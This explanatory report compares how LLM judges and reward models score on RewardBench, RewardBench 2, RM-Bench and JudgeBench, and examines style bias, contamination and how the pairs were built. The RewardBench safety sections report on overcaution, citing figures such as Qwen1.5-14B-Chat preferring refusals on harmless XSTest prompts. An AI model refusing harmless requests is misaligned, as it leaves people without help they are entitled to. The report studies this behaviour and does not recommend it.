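# Why LLM judges score differently on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench

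## What judge benchmarks measure, and how far one judge's scores differ

An LLM judge is a large language model used to pick the best of several responses or to grade a single one. Usually, a program sends the judge a prompt and two responses, and the judge picks the better one. When human evaluation would be too slow or expensive, developers use LLM judges to compare two versions of a chatbot, rank models on a leaderboard, or check the output of a product already in use. Judges make mistakes, so researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often a judge picks the better response. These benchmarks are collections of responses for which the better one is already known, or at least agreed on.

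A judge's scores can differ widely between benchmarks. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o picked the better response in 88% of cases on RewardBench but 67% on JudgeBench, although the two benchmarks appear to set the same task.

### Judges, reward models and response pairs

A reward model does a related job by different means. It gives each response a number without reference to any other response, and the higher number marks the preferred one. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which an optimiser adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe how developers make one. They collect pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, take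 a copy of a language model, change its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and train it until the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. The training rests on a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ into the probability that a person would prefer the first response:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

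Only the difference between the rewards matters here. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

LLM judges and reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, where a system samples N responses to one prompt and keeps the one that the judge or reward model ranks highest. Extra samples help only if that model can pick out the good one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that a weak judge limits how well the whole system performs.

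The basic item in these benchmarks is a response pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). In an invented example, the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The chosen response is "At 16:15." The rejected response is "Ninety-five minutes is one hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes after that is **16:05**." The rejected response is longer, shows its working and bolds its answer, but its last addition is wrong.

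An LLM judge sees the two responses as A and B, without the labels, and is correct if it picks the chosen one. A reward model scores each response separately and is correct if it gives the chosen one the higher reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs judged correctly, and Lambert and colleagues note that a model answering at random would reach 50%. Single-order accuracy is accuracy measured with each pair shown in only one order.

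This way of counting ignores how far apart the two scores are. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat differ by a single word. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the correct one, which names quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the wrong one, which names quantum entanglement. That lead of 0.01 points counts as a full success, just as a lead of ten points would. A third response repeated the error, added a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. If it were paired with the correct response, the model's scores would count as a full failure.

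Liu and colleagues attribute the high reward to the extra length. The tendency to prefer longer or better formatted responses even when their content is worse is called style bias. Position bias is a tendency to prefer the first or the second response because of its position, regardless of its content. It affects LLM judges that read both responses together, but not reward models that score one response at a time.

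Biases of this kind are failure modes, distinct ways in which a judge goes wrong, and a single verdict rarely shows which one caused an error. If a judge picks the 16:05 answer in the train example, it may have missed the faulty addition, leaned towards the answer with more working, or favoured whichever response came second. All three count as the same error when accuracy is calculated. A benchmark with many long wrong answers will expose the second weakness more than one whose responses all look alike, and two judges with the same accuracy may make largely different mistakes.

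The labels also come in two kinds. The train pair has a correctness label, which records that one response passes a check. Here the check is simple arithmetic, but elsewhere it may be a known exam answer or a unit test that runs a piece of code and inspects the result. If both answers had been right, one curt and the other friendly, no check could have separated them, and the pair would have needed a preference label, which records which response people liked better. A judge that scores well against preference labels has shown that it agrees with people's taste, while one that scores well against correctness labels has shown that it can find errors.

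### Three benchmarks, and a fourth with almost the same name

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as a first general test for reward models. Its core set has 2,985 response pairs, many of them from older datasets, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

Liu and colleagues published RM-Bench later the same year. It tests whether a reward model can detect a small error in a response regardless of the response's style. GPT-4o generated most of the responses, and each has three versions, ranging from a terse one to a long one with headings and lists.

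JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, has 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, and the label marks which one is correct.

JudgeBench is easy to confuse with JUDGE-BENCH, a different benchmark that Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had released some months earlier. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* introduced JUDGE-BENCH, which collects 20 datasets of human annotations, more than 70,000 items in all, on properties such as the fluency of a translation, the grammaticality of a sentence and the toxicity of a chat message. The judge assigns a category or a grade instead of choosing between two responses, and the paper measures how closely the judgments of 11 models match those of human annotators. GPT-4o averages 0.28 on the categorical tasks, but this is a measure of agreement corrected for chance,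 so it can't be compared directly with a percentage of pairs.

### The same judges on RewardBench and JudgeBench

Scores from separate papers are a poor basis for comparing benchmarks because each team chooses its own judges, prompts and settings. Norman and colleagues removed much of that variation by running 21 language models as judges on three benchmarks with the same prompt template. They collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The benchmarks were RewardBench, JudgeBench and MT-Bench, an older set from which they took 2,391 comparisons with preference labels from human experts.

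All judges ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, so that repeated runs vary little. For models with built-in reasoning, which can run long before an answer, Norman and colleagues turned it off or reduced it as far as the provider allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept a reasoning budget of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The results therefore describe judges that answer almost immediately, and Norman and colleagues say that reasoning could change them.

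The standard way of loading RewardBench for LLM judges puts every chosen response in position A, so a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the responses in each pair. They report accuracy as "exact match", the share of items on which the judge's one verdict agrees with the label, leaving out items that the human labellers called a tie. Neither RewardBench nor JudgeBench has ties among its labels, so exact match on these two benchmarks amounts to single-order accuracy.

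Five of the 21 judges give a fair idea of the range.

| Judge | Released | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 88.3 | 66.7 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 89.2 | 66.4 | −22.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 92.1 | 79.1 | −13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 94.3 | 95.6 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.6 | 96.4 | +0.8 |

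Some judges score much higher on RewardBench than on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, gets about nine pairs in ten right on RewardBench but about two in three on JudgeBench, where guessing would get half right. With 350 JudgeBench pairs, a score near 66% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so sampling error can't explain the gap. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, shows a similar gap, scoring 90.1% on RewardBench and 69.6% on JudgeBench.

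The main reason GPT-4o does badly on JudgeBench cannot be that it wrote the responses there, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote none of them and shows a gap of the same size. Tan and colleagues did find, however, that pairs tend to be harder for the model that produced them.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher on JudgeBench than on RewardBench, but 350 pairs are too few to establish a difference that small, so they probably do equally well on both. The other 19 of the 21 judges scored lower on JudgeBench, so it is harder for most judges. But a test that was harder in the same way for every judge would also have lowered the scores of the two strongest, and it would not have separated judges with nearly equal RewardBench scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a tenth of a point on RewardBench (94.4% and 94.3%) and by about 14 points on JudgeBench (81.7% and 95.6%).

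The strongest judges are good enough to score near the top on both RewardBench and JudgeBench, which probably explains much of why their two scores are close, but it doesn't explain their remaining errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 130 of the RewardBench pairs wrong (4.4%) and about 13 of the JudgeBench pairs (3.6%). If the RewardBench pairs were just an easier selection of the same material, a judge that can tell a right answer from a subtly wrong one on competition mathematics should have made almost no errors on them. Some RewardBench pairs must be difficult for another reason, or have labels that a competent judge could reasonably dispute.

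On MT-Bench, which has preference labels, the exact-match scores of all 21 judges lie between 78.8% and 85.1%. Llama 3.3 70B scores 84.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 84.8%, although Llama trails Opus by 29 points on JudgeBench.

Unlike most comparisons in this field, the study is recent, covers many judges and evaluates them all the same way. The paper mentions nine providers but lists models from ten, and it wrongly describes JudgeBench as including creative writing. However, its accuracy figures match in both places where they appear, and the gaps in question are far larger than errors of this size could account for.

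Norman and colleagues did not test RM-Bench, but the papers that introduced the benchmarks report scores for some of the same reward models. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3, scores 83.6% overall on RewardBench and 67.0% on RM-Bench. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7b, scores 81.6% and 65.9%. LLM judges show a similar drop to these, of about 16 points, on JudgeBench, although RM-Bench's pairs are constructed differently and style plays a large part in them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports results for two newer judges, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. Each judge's scores still differ by ten points or more from one benchmark to another.

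Both columns of the table above use the same instructions to the judge and the same rule for scoring its verdicts, so the difference in scores must come from the pairs. Pairs can differ in how the two responses were produced, how far apart they are in quality and style, and whether human preference or a check decided which one is better. Scores published by different teams can also differ because the teams used different instructions or scoring rules. Tan and colleagues report 56.6% for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, ten points below the figure Norman and colleagues obtained on the same number of pairs. Tan's team used different instructions, showed the judge every pair in both orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as errors. With plainer instructions, their figure for GPT-4o fell to 50.9%. Averaging can also change a score. The table gives the share of RewardBench pairs judged correctly, whereas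 the official RewardBench score is an average over sections, in which the 358 chat pairs count as much as the 1,431 reasoning pairs.

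## Pairs drawn from many sources: RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench consists of 23 smaller sets of pairs. Lambert and colleagues had little human preference data, so they usually labeled pairs using a known difference between the two responses. For example, one response might come from a stronger model, have a higher grade or contain a bug in its code. People then checked the pairs by hand. They were told not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would make the benchmark artificially easy, and they often discarded pairs in which both responses were wrong.

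### The four sections of RewardBench

The Chat section has 358 pairs and tests whether a model can recognise a good answer to an everyday request. Of these, 290 come from AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a reference model's answers to the same prompts. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. RewardBench takes one response from a model with a high win rate and one from a model with a much lower win rate, and labels the first as chosen. In 100 pairs, for example, the chosen response comes from GPT-4 Turbo (win rate 97.7%) and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot (26.5%). The other 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded responses from 1 to 10. The chosen response scored 9 or 10, and the rejected one scored 5 or less.

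Chat Hard has 456 pairs. In 37 of them, also from MT-Bench, GPT-4's grades lie closer together (7 or 8 against 5 or 6). The other 419 come from LLMBar, a benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in 2023 to test whether LLM judges notice when a response does not follow its instruction. A hundred of these are ordinary pairs, which LLMBar calls "Natural". The remaining 319 are adversarial, meaning that the rejected response is there to mislead the judge:

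- In 134 "Neighbor" pairs, the rejected response answers a closely related instruction from the same dataset.
- In 92 "GPTInst" pairs, GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction, and the rejected response answers that one.
- In 47 "GPTOut" pairs, GPT-4 received the original instruction and was to answer it unhelpfully.
- The last 46 pairs, "Manual", are trick pairs that people put together by hand.

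The 740 Safety pairs test whether a judge is too permissive or too cautious. In 490 of them, the cautious response is the right choice. Two hundred of these pair a refusal by GPT-3.5 with a dangerous or offensive answer from Dolphin, an uncensored version of the open model Mistral 7B. Another 136 come from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline, and 154 come from XSTest. XSTest also supplies the remaining 250 pairs, in which refusing is the mistake because the prompt only sounds dangerous (an invented example is "How do I kill a frozen computer program?"). A model that always preferred the cautious response would get about 66% on the section. Some reward models were clearly too permissive or too cautious. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal in only 18% of the dangerous pairs but got 95% of the harmless XSTest prompts right, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat got 93% of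 the dangerous pairs right but only 42% of the harmless prompts.

Reasoning is the largest section, with 1,431 pairs. HumanEvalPack, a dataset of programming tasks, supplies 984 of them, one for each of 164 tasks in six programming languages. The chosen response is a working solution and the rejected one is a buggy solution, often differing by only one or two tokens. The other 447 pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step solutions to math problems, with labels that mark the faulty steps. In these pairs, the chosen response is the reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution by a version of GPT-4.

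### Surface cues in Chat, and their reversal in Chat Hard

When a strong model writes one response and a weak model the other, the two differ in much more than correctness. GPT-4 Turbo's answer will usually be more fluent, better organised and more complete than Alpaca 7B's, so a judge with a style bias can pick it without checking its claims. Tan and colleagues avoided such pairs in JudgeBench, arguing that a weak model's errors may be too easy to spot and that a judge can go by differences in the models' styles instead of correctness.

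Length is the most obvious cue, and RewardBench controls for it in 95 of the Chat pairs. These pairs compare Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B, whose answers have almost the same average length (1,790 and 1,774 characters). More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on these pairs, so they can't have relied on length alone. Pairs of this kind can't show whether the reward models recognised the more accurate answer or just the tone and structure of a better chatbot.

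The adversarial LLMBar pairs can, because in them a polished response is often the wrong one. Suppose a prompt asks for three ways to clean with vinegar. The rejected response might be an excellent list of three ways to cook with it. A judge has to compare each response with the instruction, since the quality of the writing no longer helps. Scores for three models from 2024 show how much this changes:

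| Model | All Chat pairs (%) | LLMBar Natural (%) | Neighbor (%) | GPTInst (%) | GPTOut (%) | Manual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |

ArmoRM and Starling have the same Chat score, but on the Neighbor pairs ArmoRM gets about two in three right and Starling fewer than one in three. Starling's result is well below chance, which suggests that the features it relies on in Chat favor the wrong response in Chat Hard. LLM judges also scored much lower on Chat Hard than on Chat, though the drop was smaller. GPT-4o scored 96.6% on Chat and 70.4% on Chat Hard.

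Qwen1.5-14B-Chat does better on Chat Hard than on Chat, partly because of how Lambert's team calculated its rewards. Its developers trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs but no separate reward model. The reward for a response can still be calculated as, roughly, how much more probable training made that response. This requires the model as it was before DPO, known as the reference model. When Lambert's team left out the reference model and used only the chatbot's own probabilities, its Chat score rose by about 31 points and its Chat Hard score fell by about 29. Qwen's developers had not said which reference model they used, so both sets of scores may understate the chatbot's ability. Still, one change in the calculation moved the two scores in opposite directions, which would be odd if Chat Hard were simply a harder version of Chat.

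### Near-perfect scores and the suspicion of contamination

By late 2024 the best reward models had almost no room to improve on RewardBench's Reasoning section. Tan and colleagues report accuracies of up to 97% on its maths and code pairs, whereas top reward models reached only 64% on JudgeBench. They suspect contamination, meaning that the models saw the benchmark's items, or very similar ones, during training. They argue that developers widely use PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's maths pairs, to train reward models.

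This evidence is circumstantial, because Tan's team did not search any training set for RewardBench pairs. PRM800K can also explain only part of the high scores. Lambert's team took the maths pairs from a test portion of PRM800K, so a developer who trained only on the rest of the dataset would have seen similar solutions but not these. PRM800K also contains no code. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on Reasoning, where maths and code count equally, so it must have scored at least 94.6% on the code pairs even if it got every maths pair right. The drop on JudgeBench isn't conclusive either, since most LLM judges do worse there too.

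The maths pairs may also contain a cue unrelated to contamination. A person wrote the chosen solution and a model wrote the rejected one, so a reward model could learn to tell human from model writing. RewardBench warns that the formats in the Reasoning section may contain misleading patterns like this. It also says that some developers may have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data, which would affect Chat as well. Contamination is plausible, but these results don't show how many points it adds, and some of the 97% is surely real skill at finding bugs.

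### How RewardBench 2 was put together

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) set out to make a harder test from new material. Five of the seven authors had worked on the first version. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased requests that people typed to a chatbot and agreed to share through the WildChat project. The team compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and made sure there was no overlap. Contamination is therefore unlikely for models trained before the release, but possible for later ones.

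In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The responses come from 20 models, apart from some that people wrote. One reason for using so many models is that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they are built on. Malik's team found this when it had reward models rank eight chatbots' responses to 977 prompts. A benchmark with responses from a single model could therefore favour reward models built on that model.

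The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 (475 prompts) tests whether a judge notices false statements. Some of the wrong responses contain natural errors, which a model made without being told to, and others come from a model instructed to insert subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labeled the responses as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. RewardBench 2 dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect than the deliberate ones, but the benchmark includes both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items.

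For Maths (183 prompts), several models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the reference. A small language model marked which responses matched the reference, and the team then checked every item by hand because even strong models make mistakes at this. One rejected response in the published examples claims that an angle of 80° is greater than 90°.

Precise Instruction Following (160 prompts) adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as not using the letter "u". A short program checks whether each of the four responses meets the constraint, and only one does. All four come from the same model. If they came from different models, the response that meets the constraint might be poor and the other three good, and it would be unclear which one the judge should prefer.

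Focus (495 prompts) borrows its method from LLMBar. A language model changes the prompt slightly, and responses to the changed versions serve as the wrong answers to the original. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. One of its wrong responses describes the bombings' effect on international relations, and another describes their effect on the environment. The team checked that this method works but did not check every item, so a few labels may be wrong.

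The 450 Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. Each item has one response that declines, at least in part, and three that comply. The team left out some categories on which developers disagree, but some of the remaining labels are still debatable. In one published example, the user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labelled correct refuses and mentions the risk of infection. The subset also has no counterpart to RewardBench's 250 XSTest pairs in which refusing is the mistake, so a judge that always preferred refusals should do very well.

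Ties (102 prompts) has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 9 points, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. The order is right, but "red" and "green" are four points apart despite being equally good, while "green" and "brown" are only one point apart. Training on such rewards would push a chatbot towards saying "red" far more strongly than away from saying "brown".

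### Results by domain, and the drop from version 1

Three of the leading models in 2025 had quite different strengths:

| Model | Factuality (%) | Precise instructions (%) | Maths (%) | Safety (%) | Focus (%) | Ties (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
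| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only eight billion parameters, ranked first in the table. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 18 points on Focus but trailed it by 12 on Maths. Precise Instruction Following was the hardest domain, and 14 of the 21 best models scored below 50% on it.

The high Focus scores are striking because similar pairs in LLMBar had misled many reward models a year earlier. Training data explains at least part of the change. RewardBench 2 compares reward models trained from the same starting model on two collections of preference pairs. The best model trained on the Tülu collection scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on Factuality, while the best trained on the Skywork collection scored 93.7% and 62.9%. A reward model can evidently become very good at detecting off-topic answers without getting better at detecting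 false ones.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, on average, than on RewardBench. Some of the drop comes from having four responses to choose from instead of two. The rest comes from harder material and possibly from inflated scores on version 1. Malik and colleagues found that the two versions' scores agree less closely for other developers' models than for those they had trained themselves. They read this as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first RewardBench. This can happen without contamination if a team tries many training recipes and keeps whichever scores best.

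The evidence for this reading is suggestive at best. Malik's team trained its reward models from a few related language models and two training datasets, so their scores would probably agree more closely than those of a mixed group in any case. For 17 of these models, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.97 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), but the 17 include three very weak models, at least some of which the team deliberately trained on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.90.

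Two of the 17 models support the idea of metric capture more directly. Both started from the same language model and had the same training settings, but their training data differed. One was trained only on the Skywork collection, whose makers selected data that had produced high scores on existing benchmarks. It scored 87.1% on RewardBench and 65.8% on RewardBench 2. The other was trained on both collections and scored 85.9% and 68.0%. The Skywork-only model scored higher on the old benchmark and lower on the new one, as one would expect if the Skywork data suited RewardBench particularly well. The differences are small, though, and come from single training runs.

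### Scores in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.6% on the first RewardBench in the comparison by Norman's team, one of the highest results of 2026. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model from the same year, on both versions. With ordinary instructions, the model averaged 89.7% over the four sections of RewardBench and 68.3% over five domains of RewardBench 2 (excluding Ties), still a gap of about 21 points.

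They then gave the judge written guidance for each domain. A language model used the judge's verdicts on 100 labelled items to draft several versions of this guidance, each with procedures and principles for judging, and kept the one that worked best on those items. On the remaining items, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 93.8% on RewardBench and 86.8% on RewardBench 2, which shrank the gap to seven points. For comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 84.7% over the same five domains. Stronger models than DeepSeek-V4-Flash exist, so judges in 2026 could probably score higher than 86.8%.

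Most of the improvement on RewardBench 2 came from two domains. The Safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, and Precise Instruction Following rose from 45.0% to 76.1%, though the second figure is rough because only 60 items remained for testing. Focus gained less than four points. A judge can learn from 100 examples that refusal is the correct answer on this benchmark, without learning much about danger. Some of the apparent weakness in judgment on RewardBench 2 was therefore probably unfamiliarity with its conventions, and a higher score after such tuning doesn't necessarily mean the judge is better elsewhere.

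The guidance also transferred poorly between some domains. When Yue and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the guidance for Chat Hard, its accuracy on Chat fell by about 13% in relative terms. Guidance for Focus lowered its accuracy on Factuality by about 21%. A judge that prioritizes following the exact instruction does well on LLMBar-type pairs, but this priority can make it choose the wrong response when both answers are on topic and one is false.

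## Pairs from one model on hard questions: JudgeBench

Both responses in a JudgeBench pair address the question, but only one is right. Checking which response is on topic therefore doesn't help, though it helps a lot on the Focus pairs of RewardBench 2. Tan and colleagues assumed that if a language model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, it will also struggle to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones. They therefore looked for questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently and turned its answers into pairs.

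### From exam questions to response pairs

The questions come from three public datasets whose answers a program can check. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplies logic puzzles and competition maths, and LiveCodeBench supplies programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

For MMLU-Pro, Tan's team drew 100 questions at random from each subject and had GPT-4o answer each of the 1,400 questions five times. They discarded every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, which left 347. For example, if the correct option were C and GPT-4o answered C, C, F, C and F, the team would keep the question and use one of the C responses as the chosen response and one of the F responses as the rejected one. They then randomly picked 11 pairs from each subject.

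A program that looks for an answer in a fixed format can mark a correct response wrong. The instructions for MMLU-Pro told the model to repeat its chosen letter five times. On a question about which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right, one response correctly chose option I but ended with "IIIIi", so the program found no match. If that response had become the rejected half of a pair, both halves would have had the right answer. JudgeBench therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each MMLU-Pro and LiveBench response with the known answer regardless of format, and dropped the responses on which the two checks disagreed. This removed few responses, because the checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro responses.

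The result was 350 pairs: 154 in knowledge (from MMLU-Pro), 98 in reasoning and 56 in mathematics (both from LiveBench), and 42 in coding (from LiveCodeBench). The knowledge pairs make up 44% of the benchmark, so they affect the overall score most. They test more than recall, since the 14 subjects include maths, physics and engineering as well as law and history.

To check whether such a small set gives stable results, the team enlarged the knowledge category from 154 to 770 pairs and tested six judges on both versions. The judges ranked in the same order on both, but individual scores changed by up to about four points.

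### What a single author removes

GPT-4o wrote all the responses, so a judge can't go by differences between models' styles, as it can in RewardBench's Chat section. It also gains nothing by favouring its own writing, a tendency that earlier research had found in LLM judges. Always picking the longer response wouldn't help on average either, since correct responses average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561. A judge that did so could still make many mistakes, because the two responses in a pair can differ in length even when the averages are almost equal.

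The remaining difference between the two responses is the error itself. A judge can read both responses for a faulty step, or it can work out the answer and pick the response that agrees with it. In the MMLU-Pro pairs, the two responses end in different letters, so a judge that knows the right letter can ignore the reasoning. This shortcut doesn't work on coding pairs, because two working programs for the same problem can look very different.

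### Scores in 2024 and early 2025

Tan and colleagues gave all the LLM judges in their main comparison the same instructions, which told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. The table shows three of these judges and the best reward model tested. For the judges, a verdict that changed when the responses were swapped counts as an error.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Maths (%) | Coding (%) | Overall (%) |
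|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

The best judge overall was OpenAI's o3-mini, run at its highest reasoning effort. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the judges that did not reason at length before answering. Newer judges have since overtaken all of these models.

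JudgeBench was unusually hard for its time. The team also ran five of the judges on older sets, including MT-Bench and LLMBar. The best score among the five was 64% on JudgeBench and higher on each of the older sets. Their scores spanned 31 points on JudgeBench, about as many as on LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

Of the 67 pairs that o3-mini got wrong, 50 were in knowledge and none in coding. Long reasoning lets a judge recheck a calculation or trace a program line by line, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Some of the 50 knowledge pairs may also have doubtful labels.

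By contrast, four of the five reward models tested on JudgeBench got exactly half of the coding pairs right, which is no better than chance. Reward models write nothing before giving a score, so they have no chance to work through what the code does.

### Solving a question and judging the answers

Tan and colleagues tested whether judging answers might be easier than finding them, since a judge only has to choose between two candidates. They had four models answer the benchmark's questions directly and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. The paper appears to have swapped Llama's reasoning and maths scores as a solver, because the 63.27% printed for maths is not a possible share of 56 questions. The table corrects this.

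| Model | Overall: solved (%) | Overall: judged (%) | Maths: solved (%) | Maths: judged (%) | Coding: solved (%) | Coding: judged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

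The four models rank in the same order on both tasks, and each model's two overall scores are within seven points of each other. The shared ranking means more than the closeness of the scores, which depends on the scoring rules. A solver needed one correct answer, whereas a judge's correct verdict had to hold when the two responses were swapped. A more lenient rule would have raised the judging scores without changing the solving scores. GPT-4o's solving score also depends partly on question selection, because JudgeBench kept only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a score near 50% was to be expected.

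In coding, all four models scored 14 to 38 points higher at writing a working program than at recognising one. This is probably because a contest program can fail on a single unusual input. To find the faulty program, the judge has to work out how two unfamiliar programs behave, and its own solution does not help much with that.

In maths, all four models judged more pairs correctly than they solved themselves, although Llama did so by only one question. Here a judge can compare final answers, and it may find an error in the working even if it couldn't have produced the whole solution.

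The category scores contradict the strict claim that a judge must be able to solve a task before it can judge answers to it, although the overall scores point that way. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 21 of the 56 maths questions but judged 36 of the pairs correctly, so it was right about at least 15 pairs whose question it had failed. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, and a model that fails once might succeed on a second attempt, but the gap is wide. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37 of the 42 problems but judged only 27 pairs correctly, so it misjudged at least ten pairs whose problem it had solved.

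Reward models are another counterexample. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got 62.3% of the pairs right, while Llama 3.1 8B, the small chatbot it is built on, got 40.9% as an LLM judge. The comparison favors the reward model, whose verdict can't change with the order of the answers. Even so, 62.3% of 350 pairs is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the model reached it without writing out any working. It must have learned some signs of a wrong answer that don't depend on solving the problem.

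Being able to solve the questions therefore greatly helps a judge on JudgeBench, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to judge a pair correctly. The shortfall in coding didn't last, since o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

### The pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote

GPT-4o answers every question in the set correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, but another model may find many of them easy. To measure how much this disadvantages a model when it judges its own answers, Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This gave 270 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 51 in reasoning, 34 in maths and 31 in coding.

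On pairs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. On pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o scored 53.9%, the highest of the judges tested, and Claude scored 44.8%.

By a rough calculation, judging pairs it wrote itself may lower a model's score by about eight points. Claude leads GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails by 9.1 on its own, a swing of 16.8 points. If the handicap is the same for both models, and the two sets don't favour either model in any other way, the handicap is half the swing, and without it the two models would be almost level. Two models and two sets are too few to test these assumptions. But GPT-4o's 56.6% almost certainly understates how well it judges other models' answers, and the standard set isn't enough to tell which of the two was the better judge.

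Claude's pairs are also harder than GPT-4o's for models that wrote neither set. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov et al., 2026) tested four open models on both sets as a baseline for a new judging method. Scoring responses from 1 to 10, gpt-oss-120b picked the correct one in 79.4% of GPT-4o's pairs and 71.1% of Claude's. Qwen3.5-35B, the strongest of the four, scored 88.6% and 85.8%. The other two scored four to six points lower on Claude's pairs, and the four models ranked in the same order on both sets.

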